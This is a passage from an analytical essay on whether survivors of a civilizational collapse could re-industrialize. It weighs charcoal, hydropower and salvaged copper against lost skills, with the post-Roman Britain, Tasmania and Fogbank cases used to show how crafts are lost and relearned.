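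Brazil is a less convincing model in other ways, because its charcoal companies have tractors, chainsaws, lorries and fertilizer, and grow selectively bred trees in a warm, wet climate. They show that charcoal can support a large iron industry, but not that people with axes and oxen could run one. Sweden is a useful second example because its ironworks relied mainly on charcoal through most of the nineteenth century, in a cold country and for much of that time without motor vehicles or power saws, though their output was far smaller than Britain's.

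### How much land charcoal needs

The land needed to make iron with charcoal equals annual iron output, times the charcoal used per tonne of iron, divided by the charcoal a hectare can supply each year. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of pig iron in 1850. A modern Brazilian furnace uses roughly 0.7 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, and an eighteenth-century furnace might have used 2. Four tonnes of dry wood make about one tonne of charcoal.

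The yield of wood varies most. Good eucalyptus plantations in Brazil grow about 20 tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year. The traditional method in Britain was coppicing, in which woodcutters fell a tree such as ash or willow and let the stump sprout again. Low-tech Magazine (2020) traces the practice back to the Stone Age. In an essay partly reproduced in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell writes that each stump can be cut again after 5 to 15 years, and he puts the annual yield of British broadleaf woodland at four to five tonnes an acre, or about 11 tonnes a hectare. The historian E. A. Wrigley assumed about 5 tonnes a hectare, which is probably closer to what old coppices produced.

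| Source of wood | Charcoal per hectare per year | Land needed with a modern furnace | Land needed with an old furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian eucalyptus | 5 tonnes | 0.3 million hectares | 0.9 million hectares |
| Coppice, Dartnell's yield | 2.75 tonnes | 0.6 million hectares | 1.7 million hectares |
| Coppice, Wrigley's yield | 1.25 tonnes | 1.3 million hectares | 3.7 million hectares |

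Britain covers about 23 million hectares, so the best case would take a little over 1% of the country and the worst about 16%. Eucalyptus would not grow nearly as fast in Britain, but even slow coppice could supply efficient furnaces from under 6% of the land. Furnace design matters almost as much as the trees, so survivors with books would again have an advantage.

Iron was only one use of coal. The British also burned it to heat their homes, drive engines and make bricks and glass. Wrigley calculated, at one acre per ton, that matching the heat from all this coal would have taken 4.3 million acres of woodland in 1750, about 13% of England's area. The figure rose to 11.2 million acres, or 35%, by 1800 and to 48.1 million, one and a half times the size of England, by 1850. Dartnell assumes a higher yield, equating a hectare of coppice with 5 to 10 tonnes of coal a year. At that rate, replacing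 the 50 million or so tonnes that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between 22% and 43% of Britain.

Even Dartnell's figure would have been very hard to meet, because the same land had to feed about 21 million people. Coppicing was already well developed in Britain but, as Dartnell points out, could not keep up with demand.

If a collapse killed most people, forests would spread back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, Dartnell told 80,000 Hours, so early survivors would have plenty of wood. This advantage would shrink as the population grew. If 90% of people died and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its old level in about 230 years, or about 460 years at 0.5%. A society that had not found another source of energy by then would face rising wood prices, as Elizabethan Britain did, possibly with no shallow coal to turn to.

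But a wood-burning society would need only enough iron to build pumps, boilers and drills, not enough charcoal to replace all of Britain's coal. With these machines, it could reach the deep coal that people with picks could not. Brown objected that survivors would need machines to get the materials for making machines. Charcoal avoids this problem for fuel, at least, because trees grow back and anyone with an axe can cut them. A lack of coal could slow a second industrialization and keep it small for centuries, but it is hard to see how it could prevent one forever if people survive.

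### Heat, wind and water

Dartnell is more cautious. The Long Now Foundation quotes his answer to whether anyone could build an industrial civilization without fossil fuels as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." The most hopeful route is for a society with a fairly small population to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from wind and water. Dartnell expects this to work only in favourable places, such as parts of Scandinavia or Canada with fast rivers and large forests. It also depends on people still knowing how to build efficient steam turbines and engines, and he is not sure that this knowledge would survive.

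Electricity is the easier half of the problem. In an extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines people attaching generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, moving on to turbines and dams, and travelling by electric train and tram. None of these machines needs fuel once it is running. Windmills and waterwheels are medieval technology, and a generator is a magnet turning inside a coil of wire, simple enough that a survivor with the right book could understand it in an afternoon. Rodriguez notes that civilians made floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts during the Bosnian War.

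Rodriguez also describes researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, and the average European about 40,000, so one windmill could not meet one American's current energy use. As heat, its yearly output equals about 7 tonnes of coal, roughly what Dartnell expects from a hectare of coppice.

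Wind and water are much better at turning machinery. A steam engine that turned 3% of its fuel's heat into motion, a respectable figure in about 1800, would have to burn more than 200 tonnes of coal to do as much work as the windmill's electricity could. A society with good rivers could therefore run its mills and workshops without coal and save its wood for furnaces and kilns.

Making iron, cement, brick and glass still takes intense heat. Dartnell thinks mirrors that focus sunlight would be fairly easy to make. They can boil water, but they cannot easily reach blast-furnace temperatures, and they depend on sunny weather. Electric furnaces can melt about 100 tonnes of scrap steel with 50,000 kilowatt-hours. The steel industry already uses them so widely that Peabody (2026) lists them among the threats to its coal sales. According to Resilience, the steel already in circulation could supply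 a modest world economy for centuries. Survivors with a large hydroelectric dam might smelt very little new iron at first. Without one they would struggle, because an electric furnace needs carbon electrodes and a powerful, steady current, which a few windmills cannot supply.

A working dam might be the most valuable thing survivors could inherit. Resilience suggests that societies could form along the high-voltage lines leading from dams. This is most plausible after a milder collapse, while engineers who know the equipment are still alive. After a fall to pre-industrial farming, people would have to keep the turbines running for generations with few spare parts, or learn to make new ones. The dam itself might stand much longer than its machinery, and building a turbine for an existing dam is far easier than building both.

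Salvaged solar panels would help for a time. Dartnell, as quoted by Lall, says their output falls by about 1% a year, so they would be useless after a few generations. Hackaday's *The Dark Side of Solar Power* (2020) gives an average loss of 0.5% a year and a guaranteed life of about 25 years. If the losses compound, a panel would still produce 37% of its original output after a century at Dartnell's rate and 61% at Hackaday's, so gradual decline alone seems unlikely to make it useless. But many panels would fail completely long before then because water gets in through old seals and wiring corrodes, and the batteries would fail sooner still.

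Survivors could not easily replace the panels. Solar cells need extremely pure silicon, and Dartnell points out that the technology for making them is essentially the same as for computer chips. A society would need advanced industry, and the energy to run it, before it could make new panels. If survivors fell back to pre-industrial farming, the old panels might power radios, lights and small pumps for the first two or three generations. The panels would be worthless to a society that fell back to hunting and gathering by the time it could use them, but the rivers, forests and any remaining coal would still be there when people had learned to farm again.

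## Copper: poorer ores and leftover metal

Survivors who generated electricity from rivers and wind would still need metal to carry it. Brown thought metals would be too scarce for electricity to spread, because the easily worked ores would be gone. Copper is a good test of that claim because almost every generator and motor contains it, and miners have used up most of the rich ore near the surface. But most of the copper they dug up still exists as metal, in walls, machines and cables.

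### Why poorer ore takes more energy

An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal. Arizona Geology's *Global copper outputs and trends since 1770* (2012) gives average grades from the mining economist Phillip Crowson of 12.17% in Cornwall in the 1770s, 9.27% there in 1800, and 2.61% in Michigan in 1900. The world average was 0.75% in 2005 and 0.56% in 2023, according to AME, a mining consultancy. The early figures cover single districts, and Cornish miners sorted their ore by hand before selling it, so the rock underground was probably poorer than 12%. By these figures, about 8 tonnes of Cornish ore contained a tonne of copper in the 1770s, while it took about 180 tonnes of average ore in 2023.

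After digging up the ore, a modern mine grinds it to powder and floats the copper minerals off in a chemical froth, which leaves a concentrate of about 30% copper for the smelter. The energy for digging and grinding depends on the tonnes of ore, while the energy for smelting and refining depends mainly on the tonnes of copper. Halving the grade therefore doubles the digging and grinding for each tonne of copper but barely affects the smelting. A simplified version of the model that Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, used is:

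energy per tonne of copper = *S* + *M* / (*g* × *r*)

Here *S* is the energy to smelt and refine a tonne of copper, *M* is the energy to mine and concentrate a tonne of ore, *g* is the grade and *r* is the share of the copper that the works recover. For 2010, *S* was about 16 gigajoules (GJ) and *M* about 0.3 GJ. If *r* is 85%, the technology of 2010 would give these results:

| Grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Energy per tonne of copper |
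|---|---|---|
| 12.17% (Cornwall, 1770s) | 10 tonnes | 19 GJ |
| 2.61% (Michigan, 1900) | 45 tonnes | 30 GJ |
| 0.7% (world, 2010) | 168 tonnes | 67 GJ |
| 0.56% (world, 2023) | 210 tonnes | 80 GJ |

Better technology has roughly offset the effect of falling ore grades on the energy needed to produce copper. Rötzer and Schmidt estimate that a tonne of copper took 70 GJ in 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, and 69 GJ in 2010. Open pits had replaced many underground mines, power stations wasted less fuel, and a new type of smelter cut fuel use further. Survivors would have the poor ore without these improvements. On Rötzer and Schmidt's figures for 1930s mines and mills, ore of 0.56% would take roughly 140 GJ per tonne of copper, about as much energy as five tonnes of good coal contain. Needing twice as much energy as in 1930 would make copper harder to produce, but not impossible.

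The world is not about to run out of copper ore either. *Copper*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026), puts reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output at 23 million tonnes a year. Reserves have tripled since 1995 because higher prices and better machines made poorer rock worth mining, according to *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025). *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (Wellmer, Scholz and Bastian, 2023) estimates that 6.7 billion tonnes remain to be mined, enough for about 325 years at present output. Mining ever poorer rock does have a limit, which geologists call the mineralogical barrier. In very poor rock, according to the same paper, copper no longer forms grains of its own but sits inside the crystals of other minerals, and no affordable process can concentrate it.

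As with coal, people without machines could mine little of the copper in these totals, so Brown was largely right about the ore. Most copper now comes from deposits in which small grains of copper mineral are scattered through so much rock that nobody could pick out the good pieces by hand. Froth flotation, which separates the grains from the crushed rock, dates only from the early twentieth century. Much of the richer ore that remains is deep. Philibert and Arndt describe Polish mines that work ore of about 1.5% as far down as 1,348 metres, and Arizona Geology mentions a planned mine that would go down 7,000 feet for ore of the same grade.

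One old method does suit poor ore. Air and water turn exposed copper sulphides into an acidic liquid containing dissolved copper. This liquid is a serious pollutant around mines, but if workers run it over scrap iron, the copper settles out onto the iron. Song China made copper this way, and according to Rötzer and Schmidt, the copper industry still used the method in the 1970s. Survivors near an abandoned mine could use it with wooden troughs and rusty car parts, though only on a small scale.

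### Copper above ground

Most survivors would not need to mine copper. Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza (2013), in *Dynamic Analysis of Global Copper Flows*, traced a century of copper production through 17 kinds of product, using assumed lifetimes to estimate when each was thrown away. They found about 350 million tonnes in use in 2010, or 50 kg per person. Another 200 million tonnes was in landfill, had worn away or remained in disused objects such as dead cables. The lifetimes are uncertain, so the split between use and waste could be fairly inaccurate. The total is more reliable because it has to match the roughly 550 million tonnes mined between 1910 and 2010.

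The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) uses a later version of the model and puts the stock in use at 441 million tonnes in 2015. The association's *Stocks and Flows* shows about 9 million tonnes more copper entering use than leaving it in 2020, so the stock has probably passed 500 million tonnes by now. Miners produced most of this copper after Brown wrote. Their work depleted the ores but also built up a supply of metal that survivors could reach far more easily.

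Much of the leftover copper is also very pure. Philibert and Arndt write that two-thirds of copper goes into products in its pure form, mainly wires, cables and plumbing. Another 20% becomes brass and about 5% bronze. Survivors could melt these alloys and use them as they are. They would have to sort some of the scrap. Copper pipe, for example, usually contains a little phosphorus, which can cut its conductivity by about a fifth, so it is better to make new wire from old wire.

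Copper melts at 1,085°C, a temperature Bronze Age smiths reached with charcoal and bellows. Heating and melting a tonne takes about 0.7 GJ in theory. A furnace that wasted 90% of its heat would need 7 GJ, or about a quarter of a tonne of charcoal. That is less than a tenth of the energy modern industry uses to make a tonne from average ore. Smelting sulphide ore takes several stages and more skill, because sulphur and iron also have to be removed. *Global copper cycles and greenhouse gas emissions in a 1.5 °C world* (Watari, Northey and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes clean scrap, which factories melt directly, from dirty scrap, which has to go back through a smelter. A small population could meet its needs from clean scrap for a long time without processing dirty scrap such as circuit boards.

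The metal would also last. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that people could still work the metal in ruined cities 1,000 years after a collapse, and that even badly corroded metal would be a very rich ore. Dartnell's example was a skyscraper's frame, but the argument is stronger for copper, which corrodes much more slowly than steel. Bare copper in clean air typically loses at most about a thousandth of a millimetre of thickness a year. At that rate, an ordinary house wire 1.4 millimetres thick would take about 700 years to corrode through, and longer inside its plastic insulation. The green crust that forms on old copper is often chemically the same as malachite, an ore that is 57% copper. Divers have recovered about ten tonnes of copper ingots from a ship that sank off Turkey around 1300 BC.

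Copper would still be available to the descendants of people who fell back to hunting and gathering, even if they didn't want it for thousands of years. Finding it would be harder by then, since soil and trees would cover many ruins and the sea might cover others.

### How much copper each survivor would inherit

If a collapse killed 99% of people, about 83 million would survive. The 441 million tonnes of copper in use in 2015 would give each survivor 5.3 tonnes. The world produced 495,000 tonnes in 1900, according to Arizona Geology. The population was about 1.6 billion, so people used roughly 0.31 kg each that year. At that rate, the survivors' copper would last about 17,000 years.

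That rate is too low for an industrial society, because most people in 1900 had no electricity and used hardly any copper. If nearly all the copper went to the roughly 500 million people in Europe and North America, they used about 1 kg each.

| Copper used per person each year | How long 5.3 tonnes per survivor would last |
|---|---|
| 0.31 kg (world average, 1900) | 17,000 years |
| 1 kg (Europe and North America, 1900) | 5,300 years |
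| 3.3 kg (world average, 2023) | 1,600 years |

These figures assume that the population never grows, and that assumption matters more than the rate of use. If the population grew by 1% a year until it was back to 8.3 billion and then stopped, the copper would last only about 530 years, even at 0.31 kg per person, or about 290 years if people could find only a tenth of the stock. But the calculation also treats copper as lost after one use. Glöser and colleagues estimate that people now recycle about 45% of the copper in discarded products, and people who had to dig it out of ruins would probably waste less.

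Even 290 years would be useful, since only about 200 years separate Newcomen's steam engine from froth flotation, and survivors would have books describing both. Aluminium could also partly replace copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same thickness and is already used in most overhead high-voltage lines. Making new aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, but survivors could melt down old cable at only 660°C.

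A milder collapse would leave less copper per person. If industry failed but nearly everyone lived, each person's share would be about 53 kg, or 170 years' supply at the 1900 world average per person. Location might matter more than the amount per person. The International Copper Association counts 83 million tonnes in Europe and 86 million in the United States and Canada, so survivors in countries with little electrification might have to trade for copper or travel a long way to get it.

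### Gallium, germanium and indium

Copper is easy to salvage because people use it in large pieces, while they use gallium, germanium and indium mostly in specks and thin films. A square metre of flat screen contains less than a gram of indium, and an LED contains far less gallium. Nobody could sort these metals by hand, and a crude furnace would lose most of them in the slag.

Gallium, indium and germanium are also awkward to get from ore. Refiners collect gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and get indium and most germanium from the residues of zinc smelting. Philibert and Arndt point out that the supply of a by-product depends on how much of the main metal people mine. After a collapse, people with plenty of scrap aluminium and zinc would have little reason to refine new ore, so they would produce no gallium or indium until someone wanted those metals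 specifically.

AI processors are mostly silicon, however, and they need less of these elements than one might expect:

| Element | Use in advanced AI hardware | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Thin layers that improve transistors or help to shape the newest ones | Older transistor designs, which are slower and use more power |
| Gallium | Lasers and some power supplies, usually outside the processor | Silicon power supplies; copper cables for short links |
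| Indium | Lasers for optical links, some solders and heat-conducting pads | Copper cables; other solders and pads |
| Phosphorus | Tiny additions that make silicon conduct; acid for etching | Arsenic for the additions; other etching methods |

Only germanium and phosphorus are normally part of the processor's own transistors. The newest designs would be hard to make without germanium, but they use very little. If the germanium-bearing layers on a 30-centimetre silicon wafer total 50 nanometres thick and 30% of their atoms are germanium, the wafer holds about 6 milligrams of it. A 50-gram solid germanium lens from a thermal camera could supply about 800 wafers even if the factory wasted 90% of it, although chemists would first have to make the germanium extremely pure.

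Lasers made with gallium and indium would be useful for linking thousands of processors, since they carry data much further than copper cables can. A society without these metals could still build computers, but its largest machines would be slower. Bauxite typically contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so even a small refinery could produce a few kilograms. A society that could make advanced chips, which also requires very pure quartz and sophisticated machinery, should be able to run such a refinery.

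### Phosphorus

Phosphorus matters far more for food than for chips. Every living cell needs it, and no other element can substitute for it. Crops take it from the soil, and modern farmers replace it with fertilizer made from phosphate rock. Some of the fertilizer washes into rivers and the sea, where it becomes too dilute to collect, so a recovering civilization could not salvage it the way it could salvage copper from old buildings.

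Survivors would not need mined phosphate immediately. In 1800, before large-scale phosphate mining, the world had about a billion people, and farmers returned phosphorus to their fields in manure, bones, ash and human waste. After a collapse that killed most people, the survivors could also choose the best land. Many fields in Europe and North America still hold phosphorus from decades of heavy fertilizing.

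The shortage would come later, as the population grew and towns took food from the farms without returning the waste. Phosphate rock reserves would last about 300 years at present rates of use, but roughly two-thirds of them are in Morocco and Western Sahara. Much of the rock lies in soft beds near the surface, where people could dig it with shovels, but ships would have to carry it to distant farms. A society that had fallen to pre-industrial farming might therefore stay well below today's population until long-distance trade recovered. It would then have fewer engineers and smaller markets, which could delay re-industrialization by generations.

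Phosphorus is the most likely of these materials to hold back a whole society, because nothing can replace it in food. But Britain industrialized when almost none was being mined anywhere in the world, so a shortage is very unlikely to prevent re-industrialization permanently. A shortage of copper would probably cause little delay for the first few centuries, and a lack of gallium, germanium or indium would matter only to people who were already close to making advanced chips. Brown's case for a permanent halt looks weak for metals, because Brown considered how much had been mined but overlooked the mined metal that remains above ground.

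## Roman Britain, Tasmania and a forgotten weapons material: how skills are lost and regained

Scrap copper is useful only to people who know how to work it. Some of that knowledge is in books, but a smith who has read that steel should be cherry red before quenching still has to learn what cherry red looks like in a dim forge. People have lost skills like this before, sometimes for centuries, and even a rich country can lose one in about twenty years.

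### What a book leaves out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and can therefore store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* uses the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone can explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Laboratory work is similar. Someone who has read a lot of science but tries a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first, and will learn slowly if at all. Even an experienced scientist sometimes needs either an in-person demonstration or a long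 period of trial and error.

Some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody wrote it down, which a careful engineer could fix. Some of it concerns touch, colour or sound, which words convey badly. And sometimes the people doing the work can't record a detail because they don't know it matters.

Tacit knowledge lasts only as long as someone who has it is alive and teaching. Rodriguez expects survivors' memories to greatly speed up recovery, but thinks society would be much more likely to lose its technology once everyone who had seen it working had died.

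### Britain after the Romans

Roman rule in Britain ended in about 410. Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005), a historian and archaeologist, studies the aftermath mainly through pots, because they survive in the ground when most other goods do not. Roman potters made good, standardized wares in huge quantities, and traders carried them hundreds of miles to poor households as well as rich ones. Ward-Perkins thinks the former Roman lands did not reach this level again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

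That comparison covers a whole industry, including its customers and roads, but individual skills disappeared too, and Britain was among the regions that lost most. In an extract published by Oxford University Press (2005), Ward-Perkins writes that potters all over Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and that it did not return for almost 300 years. People also stopped building in mortared stone and brick. *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilisation 3* (2006), a blog post about Ward-Perkins's book, adds that even modest farm sheds once had tiled roofs and would not have them again for several centuries.

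Historian Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* finds that people largely lost the skills of smelting iron and copper, sawing planks, quarrying stone, tanning leather and growing garden crops, according to a summary from Boston College. The loss of so many common skills is unique in British history and prehistory.

| Craft | Disappeared | Came back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery | Early 400s | About 700 on a slow wheel, late 800s on a fast one | Probably through potters from across the North Sea |
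| Mortared stone building | 400s | About 600 in Kent, 670s in Northumbria | Through builders from the Continent |
| Coinage | Early 400s | Early 600s for gold, 670s for everyday silver | Copied from Frankish coins |

As far as anyone can tell, nobody in Britain reinvented any of these crafts. The best-documented case of crafts returning is at Monkwearmouth, a monastery that the Northumbrian nobleman Benedict Biscop founded in 674. Biscop brought back a collection of books from Rome, but hired masons from Gaul to build the church. Glaziers followed and, according to the monk Bede, taught the English their craft. The teaching did not last, and in 764 an abbot of the same monastery asked the bishop of Mainz for someone who could make glass vessels, because none of the monks knew how.

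Mortared building and coins may have first disappeared for reasons other than lost skill. Ward-Perkins concedes that mortared building was partly a Roman style of display, which people might have dropped when politics and taste changed. Coins are not very hard to make, and the early seventh-century English goldsmiths who made the jewellery buried at Sutton Hoo were easily skilled enough to strike them. Britain had got most of its coins from mints abroad, largely as pay for soldiers and officials, and the supply ended when that pay stopped.

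The loss of the potter's wheel is harder to attribute to changing fashion, because the wheel is useful whatever the fashion. People in western Britain were still importing wheel-made pots from the Mediterranean in about 500, but they did not copy them. The most likely reason is that too few people could buy pots for a potter to make a living. Once a generation had passed without apprentices, starting again would have meant finding a teacher overseas.

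People in post-Roman Britain may have forgotten how to smelt partly because they had scrap. They could rework old iron and bronze from Roman ruins, so nobody needed to train as a smelter while the scrap lasted. Survivors of a modern collapse might lose smelting in the same way and have to relearn it centuries later.

Some historians think the decline was much smaller. Their main evidence comes from Wroxeter, a Roman town near the Welsh border, where excavators who began work in 1966 found what they took to be large timber buildings from long after the end of Roman rule. According to *Wroxeter and the end of Roman Britain*, Ken Dark's "Late Antique Britain" of 1994 and Roger White's *Britannia Prima* of 2007 both use the site as their central example. Most scholars accepted the excavators' account, and many looked for the same pattern elsewhere, although Ward-Perkins and others doubted that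 town life had lasted into the sixth or seventh century. A town of timber buildings would be evidence that people were still organized, but it would not show that they could still build in mortared stone or make pots on a wheel, so the loss of those crafts does not depend on who is right about Wroxeter.

Britain fell from a rich farming society to a poor one, a smaller drop than from industry to pre-industrial farming. Its neighbours had also kept the crafts it lost. After a global collapse, survivors could relearn lost skills from others only if some other region had kept them.

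### Henrich's model of Tasmania

The people of Tasmania had no such neighbours. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, about 4,000 hunter-gatherers lived there with only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

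In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost tools they had once made. At the site of Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, unlike early European visitors, who took the Tasmanians' simple tools as a sign of low intelligence. He explains the loss by the number of people learning from one another.

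The model works like this:

1. A craft has *N* learners, each of whom tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most copies are worse than the original. The typical shortfall is α, which is large when a craft is hard to learn.
3. Copies also vary, by an amount β. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
4. The next generation copies whoever is now the best. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better.

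The average change in skill from one generation to the next is then

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where z̄ is the average skill and ln is the natural logarithm. The 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich uses for the spread of results. On that curve, the best of *N* learners is expected to be β ln *N* above the average, while the average copy falls short of its model by α − 0.577β. The equation is the gain minus the loss. Skill grows only if *N* is greater than

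*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. Suppose β is 1, and compare an easy craft with a hard one:

| Craft | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (α = 5) | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
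| Hard (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

With 800 learners, the easy craft still improves, but the hard one gets worse until people give it up for something simpler. This fits an odd pattern in the Tasmanian record, where some stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared. It also explains why useful tools did not come back. A gifted person might reinvent a good fish-hook, but each round of copying would make it worse.

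The values of α and β in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real crafts. Henrich's example of a hard craft is making the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, which took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood.

### Did Tasmanians really lose these skills?

Some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians lost many skills. Henrich's most striking claim was that they had relied heavily on fish until about 5,000 years ago and then stopped eating it altogether. Everett Bassett suggested that the old fish bones had come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in later layers when fish bones do not, and that his argument does not depend on fishing. That seems right, but without fishing there is less evidence of loss. Henrich admits that Tasmanians may never have had many of the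 missing tools, and never inventing a tool such as the boomerang is not a loss of skill. The bone tools are the clearest case of a lost skill.

Others think that Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre might have kept people warmer than clothes in a wet climate, and hunting seals might have been a better use of time than fishing. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar animals. People there used grease, but also wore sewn capes and leggings, and they caught fish with lines, spears and nets. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's and they kept in contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, their food-getting tools were as simple as the Tasmanians'. These comparisons are a good answer to the climate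 explanation, though a few island groups are a small sample.

The model does not easily explain why the decline was so slow. Bone tools lasted for more than 6,000 years after the sea rose. At the rate in the table, skill in a hard craft would fall by about 15 times the usual spread between learners in 20 generations, or roughly 500 years. For the model to produce a decline over thousands of years, the population would have to stay just below the critical number.

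The mathematics also relies on the strong assumption that everyone can find and watch the single best practitioner on an island four-fifths the size of Ireland. Henrich shows that learning partly from parents leaves the critical number unchanged, but he assumes that children copy their parents perfectly. If those copies were also worse on average, roughly only the people who learned from the best would count. The critical population would then be about four times as large if three-quarters of learners copied a parent. The result also depends on the distribution's long upper tail. With an ordinary bell curve, cutting the learners from 4,000 to 800 would lower the expected best by only about a third as much as it does with the long tail.

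Tests on other societies have given mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, but Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence as a whole does not support a link between population and complexity. Chance could also explain some losses, since a small group might lose its only two net-makers in one bad winter. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* lists both such accidents and imperfect copying as reasons that small populations lose complex technology. Henrich objects that chance alone should remove simple tools as often as complex ones, and that people should later have reinvented the useful ones.

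Whether a lost skill can be regained matters more to survivors than which mechanism caused the loss. Henrich describes how people in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific, forgot how to build canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century they had begun making canoes again, but the new ones were cruder than the old and could not travel beyond the local group of islands.

### Fogbank: eight years to restart a production line

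Skills can disappear without a collapse. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a US submarine-launched warhead. Government plants made it in the 1980s and later stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make more Fogbank.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes NNSA's attempt to make the material again. NNSA had kept few records of the process. Nearly all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and workers had dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, but it opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort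 by the laboratories and factories failed to fix the problem in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule and eight years after the programme began.

The trouble cost $69 million. Of this, $24 million was spent keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. Paying people to stay in practice is a sensible way to preserve tacit knowledge, but survivors short of food could rarely do this.

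Better records would have helped, but they would not have been enough. A 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", highlighted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the problem to an impurity. The original workers had not realized that the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their instructions would have left it out.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO found that the delay in starting the new plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded that NNSA only had to give the work some priority. In answers the Center published, however, NNSA said that retirements had made the restart harder and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

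Bad management explains why NNSA missed its deadline, but not why an agency with a pilot plant, national laboratories and a large budget had to set aside two years to relearn how to make a material its own plants had made in the 1980s. In 2000 NNSA had dropped an easier substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned NNSA that this assumption is often wrong.

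### How hard is reinvention?

In 1995, before the Fogbank programme began, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued more generally that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but the practical skills exist only in people. If the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through a process "akin to the original invention".

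MacKenzie and Spinardi cite how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Designers at the American laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even very large computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

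These comparisons probably overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Much of the Soviet effort, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, and better teaching would not have removed the need to build factories. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea, arguing that a weapons programme breaks down as it loses its materials, skills, institutions and sense of purpose. But Ritchie expects that a disarmed state could probably rebuild one if it was determined enough and accepted the time and cost.

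If relearning a technology takes about as long as inventing it did, the delay for any single one could be quite short. The first atomic bomb took less than four years to develop. The delay for a whole economy depends on how many technologies people have to relearn and whether they can do so at the same time. Twenty technologies that each took ten years would add a decade if separate teams could work on them all at once, but two centuries if each one depended on the one before. Industry has many technologies that can be relearned separately and many that depend on others. A pump-maker and a weaver can work independently, but nobody can cut an accurate screw without a good lathe.

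All of these programmes relied on a working industrial society, so they are most relevant to a collapse that only damages industry. After a worse collapse, people would also have to relearn the supporting trades.

### Eight million survivors or eighty million

In Henrich's model, the hardest craft that a population can maintain has an α/β of 0.577 + ln *N*. If everyone alive learned from everyone else, this limit would be 23.4 today, 18.8 with 80 million people (about 1% of the present population) and 16.5 with 8 million (about 0.1%). Losing 99.9% of humanity would lower the limit by only about 30%, because the logarithm changes slowly.

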